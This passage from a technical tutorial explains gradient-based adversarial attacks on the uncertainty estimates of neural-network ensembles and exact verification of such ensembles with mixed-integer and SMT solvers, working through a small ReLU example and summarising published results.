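The choice of measure determines the weights $\partial J / \partial f_m$. For a logit difference between two members, the weights are 1 and −1 for those two and 0 for the others. For the variance, each member's weight is proportional to its deviation from the average, so outliers get the most weight in the search.

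The projection depends on the norm. Suppose two inputs have changed by (0.4, −0.2) and the budget is ε = 0.3.

| Limit | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | Cut off each change at ε | (0.3, −0.2) |
| l2 | Shrink all changes by the same factor | (0.268, −0.134) |
| l1 | Reduce the size of every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the sizes sum to ε | (0.25, −0.05) |
| l0, one change allowed | Keep the largest change and undo the other | (0.4, 0) |

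Pixel values must then be clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Under the l∞ norm, the result is still the nearest permitted point. Under the other norms, the result is still permitted, because clipping never increases the change to any pixel, but it may not be the nearest permitted point.

The l1 projection sets small changes to zero, so an l1 attack can leave some inputs unchanged. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacked a network that predicts a wine's quality from 11 measurements. With a budget of 0.3, the l1 attack changed only six measurements, while the l2 attack changed all 11.

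Constraints on the outputs, such as a confident consensus on a wrong class $w$, don't fit step 5 because there is no known formula for the nearest input that satisfies them. The search usually uses a penalty instead, maximising $-D(x) - \lambda \sum_m \max(0, \tau - g_m(x))$, where $D$ is the disagreement, $g_m$ is member $m$'s smallest margin for $w$ over any other class, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily violations are penalised. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* describes an earlier attack with a similar aim. It pushes a wrong class above 95% while keeping the uncertainty no higher than on the original input.

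### Where the search gets stuck

In the running example, $f_1(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $f_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.4)$ and $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the search maximises $\lvert f_1 - f_2 \rvert$ from $x = -0.2$ with steps of 0.1. The difference grows from 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.4 at $x = 0$. Software usually takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be zero, so the gradient there is just the slope of $f_2$, and the next step goes to 0.1. There the difference is back to 0.3, and the gradient points left because $f_1$ rises faster than $f_2$. The search then alternates between 0 and 0.1. Its attack value is 0.4, below the true maximum of 0.6 at $x = 1$.

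To get there it would have to cross $x = 0.4$, where the difference between the two outputs is zero. A bigger step can jump over this dip, but only with luck. Steps of 0.7 go from −0.2 to 0.5 and then to 1, while steps of 0.5 go from −0.2 to 0.3 and back, never reaching even 0.4.

Restarts are the standard remedy. With small steps, the starting point decides the result:

| Start | Share of the interval | Result |
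|---|---|---|
| Below −0.4 | 30% | Stays put, difference 0 |
| Between −0.4 and 0.4 | 40% | x = 0, difference 0.4 |
| Above 0.4 | 30% | x = 1, difference 0.6 |

Ten random starts find 0.6 with a probability of 97%. The most common result is still the wrong one, so agreement between several runs is weak evidence that they have found the maximum. The odds also get worse quickly with more inputs. If there were 20 inputs and the objective summed this difference over all of them, a start would need every input above 0.4 to reach the maximum, which happens about once in 29 billion tries. Real objectives don't separate by input like this, but there is no reason to expect them to be easier to maximize.

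Maximising $f_1 - f_2$ without the absolute value raises the share of good starts from 30% to 50%, because every start above zero then leads to $x = 1$. From −0.2, though, the search moves left and ends with a difference of zero. It makes sense to maximise both $f_1 - f_2$ and $f_2 - f_1$, each from several starts.

Changing the measure can remove the trap. If class 2 is correct, the NLL rises with $x$ above $x = −0.4$, so the search from $x = −0.2$ reaches the worst input at $x = 1$. The trap remains for mutual information. The search stops near $x = 0$, where mutual information is 0.0049, below its maximum of 0.0058.

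**Exact agreement.** Below −0.4 both outputs are constant, so every measure of disagreement has zero gradient. At $x = 0.4$ the outputs are equal but their slopes differ, so the gradient depends on the measure. The squared difference has the derivative $2(f_1 - f_2)(f_1' - f_2')$, which is zero, although a small move in either direction would increase the disagreement. The variance has the same problem wherever all members agree. An ordinary test image on which every member is nearly certain is the obvious place to start, but it is close to exact agreement, so a random first change is useful.

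A sign step has the same length however small the gradient is, so a tiny gradient is a problem mainly when the computer rounds it to zero. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* minimises the logarithm of the variance because this worked better than minimising the variance itself. The logarithm doesn't change the sign of the gradient, so the improvement presumably comes from numerical precision.

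**Saturated softmax.** With two classes, the derivative of a member's probability with respect to its margin is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.197 at a margin of 1 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Suppose five members all favour the true class, four with a margin of 10 and one with a margin of 1. The derivative of the averaged probability is over 4,000 times larger with respect to the smallest margin than with respect to any of the others, so the search works almost entirely on that member. Once it has flipped, the averaged probability of the true class is still 0.80 and the NLL only 0.22. Another direction might have lowered all five margins together, but the gradient contained almost no information about it.

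One way around this is to search on the logits, for example by lowering the sum of the members' margins, and then compute the NLL at the points found. The search can use any objective, as long as the attack value is the real objective evaluated at a permitted input.

### Attacks on ensembles of image classifiers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked confidence without changing any predicted class. Their method computes the gradient of the confidence in the predicted class and uses its sign to take a single step, which lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in incorrect ones. If the step changes the predicted class, the method halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. Someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack. The attacker needs to know the correct labels or be able to guess them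 well.

They tested this on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. To measure the effect, they sorted the images by confidence, accepted only the most confident share, and averaged the error rate over all possible shares. For five ResNet50 networks (a standard image classifier) with an accuracy of 77.6%, this average error was 6.4% before the attack. A step that changed each pixel value by at most 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised it to 52%. This is much worse than accepting images at random, which would give 22%, and close to the 56% from the worst possible order, with every error ranked first. The NLL rose from 0.88 to 2.20.

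| ResNet50 networks | No attack | Step 0.0005 | Step 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 27% | 56% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 18% | 53% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 15% | 52% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 13% | 51% |

Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that larger ensembles are more resilient. The benefit is clear at the smaller step, 0.0005, but that is about an eighth of one brightness level, and saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase it. At 0.005, a little over one level, extra members hardly help. An attacker without access to the ensemble did less damage at this larger step, reaching 28% with gradients from other ResNet50s and 18% with gradients from different architectures.

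*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* describes attacks that don't need labels. Its experiments test only over-confidence attacks, which lower the uncertainty. One minimises the variance directly. The paper also introduces a stabilising attack, which raises the averaged probability of whichever class already has the highest. This moves all members towards the same answer, so the variance also falls. The attacks ran for 150 PGD iterations against ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, every attack reduced the ensemble's variance to about $10^{-6}$.

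A second experiment mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never seen, and rejected the most uncertain images first. Without an attack, this removed many of the unfamiliar images. Once the attack was allowed to change the unfamiliar images enough, the system rejected the familiar ones first.

The paper calls deep ensembles the least robust of the methods it tested, but it made a different comparison from Galil and El-Yaniv, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks and looked at the ranking of images. The later paper compared the size of the variance with that of Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units of one network and treats the spread over repeated runs as uncertainty. Under the same attacks, networks trained with dropout kept a variance of about $10^{-4}$, possibly because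 the random switching is hard to cancel out. Even a hundred times more variance doesn't help if both values lie far below the threshold at which the system raises an alarm.

Both papers found that attacking the variance directly is often a poor way to corrupt it. For dropout, the stabilising attack worked better than minimising the variance. Galil and El-Yaniv ranked images by the dropout variance of a small classifier, MobileNetV2. The average error reached 45% when they attacked the variance and 62% when they attacked the softmax score. When they raised the maximum step tenfold to 0.05, the error from the softmax attack fell to 44%. A gradient is accurate only near the point where it is computed, so a larger step can weaken a one-step attack, but taking many small steps avoids this.

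Arce and colleagues later extended these attacks to the entropy of a small Bayesian network for handwritten digits, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. They had to estimate each gradient from random samples of the weights. An ensemble has a handful of fixed members, so its gradient can be computed exactly, and the paper's supplement applies the attack to a deep ensemble with minimal changes. On clean data, the Bayesian network had low entropy on digits and higher entropy on letters. Attacks with an l2 budget of 0.5, or 4.6 brightness levels per pixel if spread evenly over the image, nearly erased that difference. Raising the entropy on digits was easier than lowering it on letters.

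The evidence is less clear on whether ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, also protects its uncertainty estimates. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* argues that it does, because the training makes labels harder to change and so keeps inputs away from the boundary between classes, where entropy is highest. It also makes the network less confident, so an attacker must raise its confidence further to make it falsely certain. The proof covers two classes and assumes unlimited data. Galil and El-Yaniv saw no significant benefit in an EfficientNet trained on adversarial examples, but at a step of 0.0005 its average error was 14%, compared with 29% for the normally trained version. At a step of 0.005, its error was 57%, compared with 55% for the normally trained version. These results are all for single networks, so they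 provide little evidence about whether the members of an ensemble would still disagree when they should.

### Using the worst inputs as training data

Chemists have put the same search to constructive use. Neural networks can replace slow quantum-chemistry calculations of a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms, but they fail on arrangements unlike their training data. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, trained five such networks and moved the atoms by gradient ascent on

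$$p(X)\,\sigma_F^2(X), \qquad p(X) \propto e^{-\bar E(X)/kT}$$

where $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of the predicted forces and $\bar E$ the average predicted energy. The factor $p$ takes the place of a distance ball. It falls as the energy rises, so it steers the search away from arrangements that would hardly ever occur. They then ran the slow calculation on each arrangement found, added the results to the training data and retrained the networks.

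The ammonia experiment began with 78 arrangements and added 30 per round. None of the simulations with the first set of networks stayed physically possible. With the third set, 83% did, compared with 63% for networks trained on randomly distorted molecules. Local maxima are much less of a problem here, because any arrangement on which the networks disagree is worth adding, and the method can filter out near-duplicates and points with low variance. I think the weak spot is $p$, because it relies on energies predicted by the same five networks, and these predictions are least reliable where the networks disagree most.

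### Uncertainty as an attack detector

A system could use the ensemble's spread to catch attacked inputs if they looked uncertain, but the evidence on whether they do conflicts. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty rises sharply when standard gradient attacks hit a classifier of face attributes, and recommends using it to flag such inputs. In contrast, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) finds that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lowered both entropy and accuracy on most of 16 datasets.

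The strength of the attack could account for both results. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* observed that when an attack pushes an input towards a wrong class, the variance grows while the prediction flips, then shrinks as all predictions settle on the new class. The model is therefore uncertain about the input if the attack stops soon after the flip, but confidently wrong if it continues. The paper also describes an early detector based on dropout variance that caught 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images with 1% false alarms. A later attack that also lowered the variance evaded this detector 98% of the time.

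In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) test batches of inputs instead. They compare the spread of a network's internal features, and their stability under random noise, with the same quantities on clean images. With ten fully attacked images per batch and changes of up to 4/255, the test detected the attack almost every time, and they report that it withstood an attack designed against it. The test controls the false-alarm rate on clean batches, but harmless changes in the data can trigger it. A batch test can't protect an ensemble from one bad input among many good ones.

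### What a failed attack leaves open

The claim that the two members of the running example never differ by more than 0.5 is false, but the search from −0.2 cannot refute it because it finds no difference above 0.4. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* uses the term "uncertainty span" for the range between the lowest and highest uncertainty that an attack can reach. For the same reason, this measured span is only an inner estimate, and the true span may be wider. A narrow measured span may be due to either a robust network or a weak search.

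It still makes sense to try an attack first. If it finds a difference of 0.6, the claim is false and there is no need to spend hours trying to prove it. For ensembles like Galil and El-Yaniv's, in which each network has about 25 million weights, an attack may be the only practical test. A thorough attack would use many restarts, look for both positive and negative differences, and try more than one search objective.

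Even an attack that misses the maximum reduces an exact solver's work, because the solver can discard any region where it proves that the objective never exceeds the best value found. In the running example, if the attack has found 0.4, the solver can discard the left half, because $f_1$ is zero and $f_2$ is at most 0.4 when $x \le 0$. On the right half both members are linear, so the largest difference must be at an endpoint, and checking $x = 1$ gives 0.6.

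## Encoding an ensemble for an exact solver

A gradient search can stop below the true maximum. An exact solver instead works from a list of constraints that admits exactly the combinations of input, hidden values and outputs that the networks can produce. Given enough time, it returns the true maximum and an input that attains it.

The usual encoding is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which the objective and all constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables select one of the network's linear pieces. A network can have an enormous number of these pieces, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023).

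### One input, separate hidden units

The encoding begins with a single set of variables for the input $x$ and the constraints that define the input set. The first layer of every member refers to these same variables. After that, the members share nothing. Each hidden unit has a variable $v$ for its weighted sum, which a linear equation ties to the previous layer, and a variable $h$ for the output of its ReLU. If we know that $v$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, one binary variable and four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

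$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge v, \quad h \le v - l(1-a), \quad h \le u\,a, \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

With $a = 1$, the second and third inequalities force $h = v$, and the first then requires $v$ to be at least zero. With $a = 0$, the first and fourth force $h = 0$, and the second requires $v$ to be at most zero. The constants $l$ and $u$, known as big-M constants, ensure that an inequality has no effect when it should not apply. A stable ReLU, whose input cannot change sign within the input set, needs no binary variable because either $h = v$ or $h = 0$ holds throughout the set.

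In the running example, $f_1(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $f_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.4)$. The first unit's input ranges from −1 to 1 and the second's from −0.6 to 1.4, so the full encoding is:

$$-1 \le x \le 1, \qquad a_1, a_2 \in \{0, 1\}$$

$$h_1 \ge 0, \quad h_1 \ge x, \quad h_1 \le x + (1 - a_1), \quad h_1 \le a_1$$

$$h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \ge x + 0.4, \quad h_2 \le x + 0.4 + 0.6(1 - a_2), \quad h_2 \le 1.4\,a_2$$

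$$f_1 = 2h_1, \qquad f_2 = h_2$$

The solver maximises $f_1 - f_2$ and $f_2 - f_1$ in separate runs. There are four settings of the binary variables:

| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Permitted inputs | Largest $f_1 - f_2$ | Largest $f_2 - f_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x up to −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | x from −0.4 to 0 | 0 | 0.4, at x = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | x from 0 to 1 | 0.6, at x = 1 | 0.4, at x = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | None | – | – |

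The two maximisations return 0.6 and 0.4, so the members never differ by more than 0.6.

A solver rarely has to check every row. It starts with the linear relaxation, which lets each $a$ take any value from 0 to 1 and is quick to solve. For $f_1 - f_2$ the relaxation gives 0.6, and the real networks reach that value at $x = 1$, so 0.6 is the true maximum. For $f_2 - f_1$ it gives 0.7, because at $x = 0$ setting $a_2 = 0.5$ allows $h_2 = 0.7$, although the real second member outputs 0.4 there. The solver then splits the problem on $a_2$. The maximum is 0 with $a_2 = 0$ and 0.4 with $a_2 = 1$, so the true maximum is 0.4. This procedure is called branch and bound.

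The most important part of the encoding is that all members share the same input $x$. If each member had its own copy, the two maximisations would return 2 and 1.4.

### Where the constants come from

*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) states that the big-M constants must be valid bounds on the unit's input. Suppose someone sets the first member's upper constant to 0.5 instead of 1. Since $h_1$ must be at least $x$ and at most 0.5, the encoding silently excludes every input above 0.5. The solver then reports 0.1 as the proven maximum of $f_1 - f_2$.

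Constants that are too wide keep the encoding correct but slow the solver. If the second member's constants were −10 and 10, the true maximum of $f_2 - f_1$ would still be 0.4, but the relaxation would give 5.2 instead of 0.7. With thousands of units, such loose starting values leave the solver with far more cases to split. The common shortcut of using the larger of $-l$ and $u$ on both sides also loosens the relaxation. Here it replaces −0.6 and 1.4 with ±1.4, which raises the relaxation's value from 0.7 to 0.9.

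Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compute a separate lower and upper bound for each unit before the main problem starts. There are three standard ways to do this. Interval arithmetic combines the ranges of the previous layer as if each unit could reach its extremes independently. Linear programming minimises and maximises the unit's input over the relaxation of all earlier layers. The third way solves the same two problems with the binary variables kept whole. We can compare them by treating $f_1 - f_2$ as a unit in a further layer, with weights 2 and −1 on $h_1$ and $h_2$:

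| Method | Range of $f_1 - f_2$ |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1.4 to 2 |
| Two linear programs | −0.7 to 0.6 |
| Two mixed-integer programs | −0.4 to 0.6 |

Methods that give tighter bounds take longer and are often unnecessary. Once a quickly computed bound shows that a ReLU's input cannot change sign, a tighter one does not improve that unit's encoding. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for units whose input might still change sign. On a small convolutional digit classifier, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, this cut the average time per image from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds. Computing bounds took nearly all of the 3.5 seconds, and solving the main problem took 0.08 seconds.

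The size of the input set strongly affects the solving time. In a second test, they computed the bounds for arbitrary images instead of the ball around the given one, and the average time rose to 58 seconds and the number of subproblems from about 2 to 650. Small balls also explain how they could verify networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, since most of those units were stable. The classifier in the timing test was trained to be provably robust. The 2023 survey notes that the training method can greatly affect how hard a network is to optimise over, so an ordinary ensemble of the same size may take much longer.

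One can do this preparation for the ensemble members one at a time or in parallel, because the range of a hidden unit depends on the input set and on earlier layers of the same member. Only the main problem has to contain all the members.

Even with tight constants, the relaxation can allow outputs that the network can't produce. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ with inputs between 0 and 1. The exact bounds on the ReLU's input are −1.5 and 0.5. At the corner (1, 0) the true output is zero, but the relaxation allows up to 0.25, because the four inequalities depend only on the weighted sum, not on the individual inputs. The tightest possible convex relaxation allows only zero there. The number of inequalities it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a solver adds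 only those that its current solution violates.

*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* discusses a compromise that divides the unit's inputs into groups and gives each group its own variables. Using a single group gives the same relaxation as the big-M version, while using one group per input gives the tightest relaxation but requires many more variables.

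### Adding the ensemble's output

**Sums and averages.** The average of the members' outputs, or of their logits for one class, can be written as a linear equation without binary variables. So can the difference between two members' outputs.

**Absolute differences.** When the objective adds up many absolute differences, one can avoid separate runs by giving each difference $d$ its own binary variable $b$. If $d$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the solver maximises a new variable $t$ subject to

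$$t \le d - 2l(1 - b), \qquad t \le -d + 2u\,b$$

With $b = 1$, the first inequality becomes $t \le d$ and the second has no effect. With $b = 0$, the second applies and the first has no effect. In the running example, the range from −0.7 to 0.6 gives the constants 1.4 and 1.2, and one run of the solver returns 0.6.

**The chosen class.** Let $s_k$ be the ensemble's score for class $k$. The ensemble picks class $k$ if $s_k \ge s_j$ for every other class $j$. It picks a class other than the correct class $y$ if $s_k \ge s_y$ for at least one wrong class $k$, which is a disjunction. A MILP can express this disjunction with one binary variable per wrong class, exactly one of which must equal 1, and a big-M constant that switches off the inequality for the classes whose variable is 0. Before adding these variables, one can drop any class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest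 possible score.

**Vote counts.** Let the binary variable $q_{m,k}$ equal 1 if member $m$ votes for class $k$, and require each member to cast one vote. With a large enough constant $C$, the inequalities

$$z^{(m)}_k - z^{(m)}_j \ge -C(1 - q_{m,k}) \quad \text{for every } j \neq k$$

ensure that a member can vote only for a class with its highest logit. Five members and ten classes need 50 binary variables and 450 inequalities. The number of wrong votes is then $\sum_m (1 - q_{m,y})$, which the solver can maximise directly. To find the most divided vote, it minimises a variable $t$ that must be at least as large as the vote total of every class.

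These inequalities let a tied member vote either way, so the solver could return a split vote at $x = 0$ in the running example. Requiring a lead of 0.001 for every vote would rule out that answer, but it would also remove half of the interval from the input set, because the first member is tied for all $x$ up to 0 and could not vote there.

### Yes-or-no queries or direct optimisation

A MILP solver can maximize an objective directly. A verifier that returns only SAT or UNSAT can still be used to find a maximum by bisection. In the running example, interval arithmetic bounds $\lvert f_1 - f_2 \rvert$ between 0 and 2. The first query tests whether any input gives a difference of at least 1. None does, so the maximum lies between 0 and 1, and the next query tests 0.5.

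| Query | Is there a difference of at least … | Answer | Maximum now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | No | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 | No | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.5625 | Yes | 0.5625 and 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.5938 | Yes | 0.5938 and 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.6094 | No | 0.5938 and 0.6094 |
| 8 | 0.6016 | No | 0.5938 and 0.6016 |

Eight queries bring the interval below a tolerance of 0.01, since $2/2^8$ is about 0.008. A tolerance of 0.0001 would take fifteen. A good attack considerably reduces the number of queries. If a gradient search has already found 0.6, a single query at 0.61 is enough.

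The drawback of bisection is that every query restarts the search on the same networks. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) instead builds the optimisation into the verifier. It extends Marabou, an open-source successor to Reluplex that uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case distinctions with arithmetic. Marabou keeps each ReLU as a choice between two cases, $h = v$ with $v \ge 0$ or $h = 0$ with $v \le 0$, and chooses between them only when necessary.

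The extended version, MarabouOpt, solves a linear program in which every undecided ReLU only has to satisfy $h \ge 0$, $h \ge v$ and its numerical bounds. If the result is below the best value found so far, MarabouOpt discards the region. If the solution satisfies all the ReLUs, it is the true optimum for that region. Otherwise, MarabouOpt picks an undecided ReLU and splits the region in two. In the running example, this relaxation gives 1.4 for $f_2 - f_1$, twice the big-M value, but splitting once on the second member's ReLU again gives 0.4.

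Strong and colleagues compared MarabouOpt with MIPVerify, the MILP verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, and with bisection using ordinary Marabou and a tolerance of 0.0001. All the problems involve single networks. In some, the goal is to find the largest output or the largest difference between two outputs, and in others, the smallest input change that causes a specified error. Each run used one processor and had a two-hour limit. The table gives the number of problems solved and, in brackets, the average time for those solved, calculated from the published totals.

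| Problem | MIPVerify | Bisection | MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest output, aircraft taxiing (180) | 180 (18 s) | 120 (169 s) | 126 (49 s) |
| Largest output difference, collision avoidance (180) | 90 (13 s) | 82 (1,310 s) | 97 (638 s) |
| Smallest change, collision avoidance (225) | 138 (2,178 s) | 123 (4,103 s) | 174 (1,301 s) |
| Smallest change, digits (200) | 61 (1,625 s) | 29 (1,838 s) | 14 (944 s) |

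The averages cover different sets of problems, so the counts are the better guide. Direct optimisation beat bisection in three of the four groups, while on the digits bisection solved twice as many. MIPVerify and MarabouOpt had different strengths. MIPVerify alone solved 86 problems and MarabouOpt alone solved 36, of the 522 that at least one method solved. (Current verifiers are much faster than these versions, which the section on branch and bound takes up.)

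The same experiments measured how far gradient methods fall short of the true maximum. Projected gradient descent took a median of 0.19 seconds per run. Many results were close to the true maximum, but some were substantially lower. L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the objective, came closest overall.

### Letting the members disagree about the input

Each unstable ReLU adds a binary variable, so if each of five members has 100 unstable ReLUs, the ensemble has 500 binary variables. The encoding connects the members only through the input and the objective. Wang, Lozano and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing over an ensemble of neural networks*, use this structure to divide the problem. They look for the input with the best average prediction, such as the wine composition with the highest predicted quality, but the method works for any objective that is a sum of one term per member,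 including $f_1 - f_2$.

Their algorithm first tightens the big-M constants. Computing every constant with mixed-integer programs would take too long, so they do this only for units where the relaxation is loose. To find these units, they start with bounds from linear programs, solve 1,000 subproblems of the main search, and record how far each unit's output in the relaxation exceeds the true ReLU output. In one of their examples, a unit has bounds −20 and 10, and the relaxation allows an output of 5 for an input of −5, where the ReLU returns zero. With a lower bound of −5, the same input would force the output to zero. For each unit with a large average excess, they run two mixed-integer programs with a limit of five seconds each. If the solver runs out of time, the best bound it has proved is still valid.

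In tests on single networks, this procedure needed an average of 59 mixed-integer programs per network, compared with 151 for treating every unit. It improved the starting bound by 74% relative to linear programs, almost as much as the 78% from treating every unit.

The first phase then runs the ordinary encoding for up to three minutes. If that doesn't finish, the second phase gives each member its own copy of the input and replaces the requirement that the copies be equal with a price on their differences. This is called a Lagrangian relaxation. For the running example, with copies $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a price $\mu$, it maximises

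$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 0.4) - \mu(x_1 - x_2)$$

The $\mu$ term vanishes when the copies are equal, so the maximum over all copies, equal or not, is an upper bound for every $\mu$. It splits into one small problem per member. With $\mu = 0$ the bound is 2, because the first member's maximum is at $x_1 = 1$ and the second's is at some $x_2$ below −0.4. With $\mu = 1$ the first member contributes at most 1 and the second at most −0.4, so the bound is 0.6, which is the true maximum.

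Even the best Lagrange multiplier can leave the bound loose. For $f_2 - f_1$, the best multiplier is 0.7 and the bound is also 0.7, compared with a true value of 0.4. The algorithm then splits the range of the input variable on which the copies disagree most and repeats the process on each part. Once the ranges are very small, it returns to the ordinary encoding with a shared input.

Wang and colleagues tested 144 problems with ensembles of three or five networks and up to 800 hidden ReLUs. The two-phase algorithm solved 97 of them within an hour each. They also adapted the method from *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* to ensembles, and it solved 56. This older method was often faster on easy problems. For example, it took 78 seconds on three small networks trained on wine data, while the two-phase algorithm took 307 seconds.

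The method reaches its limit on the largest wine ensembles, which have only 11 inputs. After an hour, the upper bound still exceeded the best value found by 89% on average, and computing the constants had taken more than three quarters of the time. The older method's gap was over 20,000%. These problems cover wide input ranges, so they are harder than problems limited to a small ball around one input would be for the same networks. However, image classifiers have many more inputs and usually more ReLUs.

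### Attacks that choose at random

*Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) encodes a different threat, in which the system answers with one of its classifiers and the attacker doesn't know which. Suppose there are two classifiers, and moving an image to the left fools only the first while moving it to the right fools only the second. Either move alone leaves one classifier correct. An attacker who picks between the moves with equal probability has a one-half chance of fooling whichever classifier answers.

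The encoding contains a fixed number of attacks. Attack $i$ has a probability $p_i$ and its own change to every image in a small data set, and the l1 norm limits each change. For every classifier, attack and image, a binary variable $e$ equals 1 if the classifier is wrong. The constraints require the average error, weighted by the attack probabilities, to reach a threshold α for every classifier. This involves the product of $p_i$ and $e$, which isn't linear. A new variable $c$ can stand for it because $e$ is binary:

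$$c \ge p_i - 2(1 - e), \quad c \le p_i + 2(1 - e), \quad c \le 2e, \quad 0 \le c \le 1$$

With $e = 1$ the first two inequalities force $c = p_i$, and with $e = 0$ the third forces $c = 0$.

The encoding grows quickly because each classifier must appear once for every attack and image. Three classifiers, two attacks and four images need 24 network copies. A full proof may need many attacks, but Gross and colleagues show that $(N+1)^M$ are always enough for $N$ images and $M$ classifiers, which is 125 in this example. If α is 1, a single attack is enough, because every attack the attacker might choose must then fool every classifier on every image. Nearly all their robustness proofs are for this case. They also prove that deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all instances.

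They gave the problem to an SMT solver, Z3, and to a MILP solver, Gurobi, with a limit of two hours. The classifiers separated two digits or two traffic signs in images of at most 10 by 10 pixels. Of the 14 problems in their main comparison, Z3 solved four, in 156 to 403 seconds, and never completed a proof of robustness. Gurobi solved 13, all in under two and a half minutes. The comparison is weak evidence about SMT methods in general, because Z3 is a general-purpose solver without Marabou's special treatment of ReLUs.

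The experiments also show the benefit of analysing the members together. When Gross and colleagues computed the best attack on each classifier separately and chose among these attacks at random, the expected error was 0.33. The best of these attacks had an error between 0.25 and 0.75. On the same problems, they used the joint encoding to find attacks with an error of 1, meaning that every classifier was fooled on every image.

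The binary error variables are the useful part for uncertainty estimates. If all members receive the same input and there is only one attack, their sum is the number of members that are wrong, so the solver can search for the input on which the most members fail.

### Verifying a vote among five digit classifiers

In *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025) used Marabou to check whether ensembles of five digit classifiers keep their predictions when one member fails. A failed member was a network trained on only seven of the ten digits.

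Replacing one ensemble member with a failed one had little effect on ordinary test images. It lowered accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points and changed the predicted class on at most 1.2% of the images. Confidence changed more, with the average lead of the top class falling by about a tenth.

The formal analysis asked whether any input makes two ensembles pick different classes. It had three tasks:

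- **Model failure** compares the intact ensemble with one in which a failed network has replaced the first member.
- **Leave-one-out** compares the ensemble containing the failed member with the four intact members alone.
- **Equivalence** compares the ensemble containing the failed member with itself, so the right answer is always UNSAT.

In the encoding, all networks share the input variables, and an offset gives their other variables distinct numbers. For each class, a new variable equals the sum of the members' logits. The final condition is a disjunction over pairs of classes $(i, j)$, where class $i$ has the highest sum in the first ensemble and class $j$ has a higher sum than $i$ in the second. The two ensembles in the model-failure task have four members in common, so the query contains six networks instead of ten.

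Each query had a time limit of 1,200 seconds and ran on a machine with 32 GB of memory. Each architecture had 50 ensembles. The sizes below are for the model-failure task.

| Architecture | ReLUs | Variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no hidden layer | 0 | 864 | Mostly SAT for model failure and leave-one-out |
| One hidden layer of 32 units | 192 | 1,248 | The same, with some crashes on equivalence |
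| One hidden layer of 64 units | 384 | 1,632 | The same, with some crashes on equivalence |
| Convolutional, 16 filters | 64,896 | 130,656 | Out of memory every time |
| Convolutional, 32 filters | 129,792 | 260,448 | Out of memory every time |

Most of the completed failure queries were SAT, so a failed member can change the vote on some input even though it rarely does so on test images. The solver constructed the counterexamples, which need not look like digits. Some queries were UNSAT, which Kovács and colleagues interpret as agreement on all inputs.

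They suspect that Marabou couldn't handle the overhead of the convolutional layers and plan to investigate. The number of ReLUs is a plausible cause by itself. A convolutional layer applies each filter at hundreds of positions, so even the smaller convolutional network has about 170 times as many ReLUs as the larger fully connected one. Tjeng and colleagues handled similar numbers only because they limited inputs to a small ball around each image, which made most units stable, and a query about all inputs has no such limit.

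The crashes on the equivalence task are more surprising. The reported variable counts imply that both copies of the ensemble used the same sums. The query then requires one sum to be both at least as large as another and smaller than it, which is impossible whatever the ReLUs output.

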